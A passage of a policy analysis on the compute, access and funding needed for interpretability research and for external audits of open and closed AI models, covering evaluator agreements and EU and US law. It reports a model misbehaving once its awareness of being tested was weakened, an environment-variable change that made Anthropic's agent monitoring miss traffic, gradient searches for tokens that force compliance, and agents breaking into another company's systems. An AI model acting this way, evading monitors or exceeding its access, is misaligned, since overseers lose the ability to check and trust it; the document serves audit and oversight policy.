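One of those machines is DeltaAI in Illinois. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists 608 H100s, of which 528 are reserved for NSF and NAIRR. Running all year, they provide about 4.6 million GPU-hours, and they could in principle retrain the whole Gemma Scope suite in under three days. But interpretability projects compete with every other field for this time. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes NDIF alongside projects on identifying crop pests and planning treatment for cervical cancer. If 900 teams shared this part of DeltaAI equally, each would get about 5,100 GPU-hours a year.

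Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each containing an H100-class GPU. The European Union's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, gives researchers time on machines such as LUMI in Finland, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 GH200s. A project allocated enough time on any of these machines could train large dictionaries.

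Supercomputers are less convenient for the short experiments that make up much of interpretability research. *eDIF* notes that LUMI and MareNostrum 5 aren't designed for interactive work on a model. Supercomputers usually run each job for a fixed time and then clear the machine, so a researcher may have to wait in a queue and reload a huge model to run a test that takes seconds. The eDIF team ran into this problem when it moved its software to a cluster at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg.

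Computing centres can keep models loaded. The centre at Erlangen runs a shared language-model service, and NHR@FAU (2026) reports that the service had issued more than 200 access keys and handled up to a million requests a day. Services of this kind normally return only text, so researchers can't use them to read or change activations. Adding that access would take new software, but the centre already has the chips and the users.

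### Costs that nobody shares yet

With NDIF, a university group can patch activations in Llama 3.1 405B but can't train a full set of dictionaries for it. Collecting activations for 8 billion tokens, the amount used for many of Gemma Scope's dictionaries, would occupy all of NDIF's H200s for about 19 days and shut out other users. Downloading one layer's activations would then take about 50 days at 60 megabytes a second, the network speed in one of NDIF's tests. Reusing a smaller set of activations many times, which worked well for dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B, could reduce both times by a factor of about 25.

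The next table gives the estimated compute needed to train tools for this model on 8 billion tokens, including the compute for running the model itself.

| Tool for Llama 3.1 405B, with 262,144 latents per layer | H100-hours | Compute cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for one layer | about 3,800 | $11,000 |
| Dictionaries for all 126 layers | about 32,500 | $98,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | about 930,000 | $2.8 million |

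An equal share of DeltaAI would be enough to train a dictionary for one layer. Training dictionaries for every layer would take about as much compute as Gemma Scope did, which a national programme could provide but would have to treat as a major project. The cross-layer transcoder would have about 35 trillion parameters. Storing them at two bytes each would take 70 terabytes, more than the combined GPU memory of DeltaAI, and training would need several times that much memory. Code that skips inactive latents would reduce the compute, but not the memory needed to store the parameters.

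These estimates leave out trial runs, storage and salaries. Computing grants don't usually pay for the engineers who build such a tool, or for the hours people spend reading its results. A published tool also covers only the models its makers chose, so somebody has to pay for a new one when better models appear. For sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind has mostly paid, but it has cut back its own research on the method, so universities that rely on its autoencoders can't be sure there will be a third set.

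## Funding and access for the analysis of closed models

A university group that won enough time on DeltaAI could train dictionaries for every layer of Llama 3.1 405B for about $98,000 in compute. It couldn't do the same for Claude or GPT at any price, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' parameters secret. Their commercial interfaces return only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but activation patching requires overwriting activations, and sparse autoencoders need billions of activations to train on.

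The compute also has to be close to the weights. Downloading the activations needed to train a dictionary could take weeks, as with Llama 3.1 405B, and developers are unlikely to send that much internal data to an outsider. An auditor of a closed model therefore has to run experiments in the developer's data centre, on chips the developer could otherwise use to train models or serve customers.

### Why text alone may not be enough

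Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box auditors can also read or change activations, gradients and weights. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

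One argument for giving auditors access to gradients is that it makes searching for failures much more efficient. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Now suppose the auditor wants to find 20 tokens that, when added to a request, make the model comply with it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to change one of the 20, and a black-box auditor would need a separate run to test each. With gradients, one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for all 2 million, and the auditor can then test the best few hundred exactly. Attribution patching uses the same shortcut and carries the same risk that the estimates are wrong.

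Auditors with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model. If a few hours of training restore a dangerous ability, the safety training had only suppressed it, and anyone who stole the weights could restore it too. Casper and colleagues also argue that explanations based only on a model's outputs are often unreliable.

The strongest support for white-box access is probably an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to misbehave in tests once researchers weakened its recognition that it was being tested. A black-box auditor couldn't have run that experiment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also lists models' awareness of being tested among its reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough.

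Apollo Research's other two reasons have little to do with activations. Models can do harm inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026, when one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. Changing one environment variable made the system misclassify agents' traffic, so that monitoring was much less likely to cover it. Finding this flaw required knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, but not of any model's activations. Similarly, in the experiment with a planted goal, investigators who could search the training data found the goal without an NLA.

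There is good evidence that auditors need more than a model's text, but how much access they need depends on the question. White-box access lets an auditor do everything that black-box access does, so the arguments against it are about security, secrecy and the time it takes.

### Security and secrecy

Developers worry most that model weights will leak. Charnock and colleagues explain that remote evaluations often involve sending credentials over the internet, and that the risks may be greatest for interfaces that expose activations or weights. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

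Even limited access can reveal a model's design. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent under $20 to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, and with it the size of the models' activations, using only the token scores available through the public interface. An auditor who reads activations sees their size immediately and can also count the layers, which is enough to estimate the number of parameters. An ordinary interpretability paper states the layer and the size of the dictionary, so it could disclose what a company wants to hide.

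Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work in the developer's offices on company-managed devices, with limits on what they can take away. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners.

A developer could also run a private version of NDIF and limit how much data it returns. At 10 megabytes a day, copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 38 years. But a limit on volume wouldn't protect architectural details, which fit in a few bytes, so the developer would still need an agreement about what evaluators may publish.

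### What the current agreements cover

Outside evaluators have mostly worked with text. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw written reasoning.

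Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". InternetUA reports that the team has six members, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

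| Evaluator and developer | Access to activations or weights | Compute | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not named in the reported terms, but access is similar to that of internal risk teams | No payer named in the reported terms | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints; activations not named | OpenAI provides it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
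| METR at OpenAI | Sampling from checkpoints of one large training run | Resources to be agreed | Independent, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models' raw reasoning, transcripts and evaluations; activations not named | OpenAI pays | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses model internals | Uses Goodfire's platform; no payer named in the quoted terms | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

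Only Goodfire's agreement explicitly includes model internals in its quoted terms, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI may still learn a great deal from it, but the public gets less than it would from an independent audit. METR's access at Anthropic could include interpretability tools, since Anthropic's assessors use white-box methods, but the general promise of similar access isn't enough to confirm that it does.

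In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce explains that it accepts no fee and that OpenAI pays for the compute in the six-week pilot, so compute does not seem to be Transluce's main obstacle. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an OpenAI employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

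Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners.

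Anthropic's redaction rights are narrower. They cover categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Redactions of model architectures matter most for interpretability, because METR might have to leave out details that other researchers would need to judge an experiment.

Developers' redaction rights haven't prevented all criticism from outside reviewers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but published its view that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

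In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection applies to all five agreements. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but banks can't remove their examiners.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

Developers can also fund interpretability from their own budgets. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, whose plans included automated interpretability.

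In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of compute it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that month that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

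OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would buy later. If OpenAI's total compute grew fourfold each year, the promised amount would equal 5% of the total after one year and about 0.3% after three. OpenAI never explained publicly how it would measure the 20%, so outsiders couldn't check whether it kept the promise.

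Developers still publish little that would allow such a check. Anthropic's October announcement describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. The closest figure for interpretability is probably Google DeepMind's estimate for Gemma Scope, but it covers one release for one family of small models and isn't given as a share of the company's budget.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on evaluators' access. It requires signatories to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also asks signatories to give evaluation teams enough time, compute and access, which may include a model's internals where appropriate. It leaves much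 of the judgement about what is appropriate to the developer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give some outside evaluators free access to a released model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. This part of the code doesn't require access to activations. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission binding powers to examine closed models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began in August 2026. The Commission can use them when other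 information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks, so they don't amount to routine white-box audits.

US rules require less. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the law. Such an audit could cover interpretability if the company had committed to it in its published framework, but the provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote don't require white-box access. California's SB 53 requires developers to summarize their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

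### What grants can buy

Several funders pay for research that outsiders could do with better access to closed models. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025, including several kinds of interpretability work. Applicants could request funding for compute and commercial model access. At about the same time, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Its grantees could also get computing support from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models through the company's commercial API.

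The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 its funding had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and it had selected its first 60 grants. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If the full amount were divided equally among 60 projects, each would get about 36,000 H100-hours, at $3 an hour and $1.30 to the pound. By the earlier estimates, that is just enough to train dictionaries for every layer of Llama 3.1 405B.

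None of these programmes gives its grantees a general right to read a closed model's activations, and only the developer can provide that access. Grantees can spend the money on open models or on text from closed ones, so grants alone will tend to move interpretability research towards open models.

### Who pays and who can refuse

Four proposals could make it easier to use costly methods on closed models. They differ in who would pay for the work and who could prevent it.

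| Proposal | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of training compute | The developer | The developer, by choosing what counts and which projects to run |
| A compute quota controlled by evaluators | The developer | The developer, by restricting what evaluators can read |
| Publicly funded audits | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | The developer, unless the law requires access |
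| A required standard of evidence | The developer | The regulator, by rejecting the evidence |

A fixed share of training compute would be affordable, since 1% would cost about $1.7 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for far more spending on safety as a whole, asking companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

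Checking that companies devote a fixed share of their compute to interpretability would be harder than providing that compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, with its purpose, user, model and chip-hours, and publish audited totals. They argue that additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a 1% share for interpretability would be smaller than the error. Companies would also disagree about what counts toward the share. Goodfire's work at OpenAI covers monitoring, debugging and alignment, and better debugging could make a model more capable as well as safer. A company could also use its whole share on probes, so the requirement might not support methods that need more compute.

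With a quota, outside evaluators would choose the experiments. A quota of 0.1% for the same model would provide about 56,000 H100-hours, worth $170,000. That would be more than enough for probes, lenses and patching, and probably enough for dictionaries at a few layers, but not enough for a cross-layer transcoder. White-box work of this kind needn't cost more than analyzing transcripts. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, AI-assisted analysis of the transcripts cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, according to Charnock and colleagues.

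A compute quota is useful only if evaluators have the right to use it. OpenAI pays for Transluce's compute but decides on requests for more access, so evaluators could have many chip-hours they can't use because they lack permission to read activations. An agreement would need to reserve chips for evaluators at set times and let them run any experiment within agreed security rules. Developers have good reason to log what evaluators do, but they could use the logs to learn which tests to prepare for.

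An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to soften its findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Public funding would reduce the pressure on evaluators, but would not give them access to the developer's data centre.

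US banking supervision combines independent funding with compulsory access. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency covers its costs by charging fees to the banks that its examiners have a legal right to inspect. A similar levy on AI developers could be small. At 1% of the compute cost of one 10^26-FLOP training run a year, it would pay for six evaluators at $100 an hour and leave about $470,000, enough for over 150,000 H100-hours. It would be harder to pass a law giving evaluators a right of access and to find enough people with the necessary skills.

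Rules could specify what a developer has to demonstrate instead of which method to use. A rule written in 2024 might well have named sparse autoencoders, and developers would then have had to keep training them even after probes did better on detection. Under a standard of evidence, a developer could use whichever method worked, and a regulator could reject a weak case regardless of the method. The regulator would need the legal power to delay or restrict the model and enough expertise to recognise weak evidence.

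The choice of standard would largely determine which methods developers used. If a rule required a failure rate below one in 1,000, a developer could show this with 95% confidence by running about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and would not need to look inside the model. But this works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for a model that recognises tests. A stricter rule could require evidence that the result still holds when researchers suppress that recognition.

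A regulator could keep explanatory methods in use by asking developers for predictions based on their explanations. OpenAI's researchers used their account of a bracket-counting circuit to predict an error that nobody had seen. Similarly, a developer could be required to explain a dangerous behaviour and use the explanation to predict which new prompts would cause it. An independent evaluator would then test the predictions. A cheap method that passed would be acceptable. If only a more expensive method passed, the developer would have to pay for it or accept restrictions on the model.
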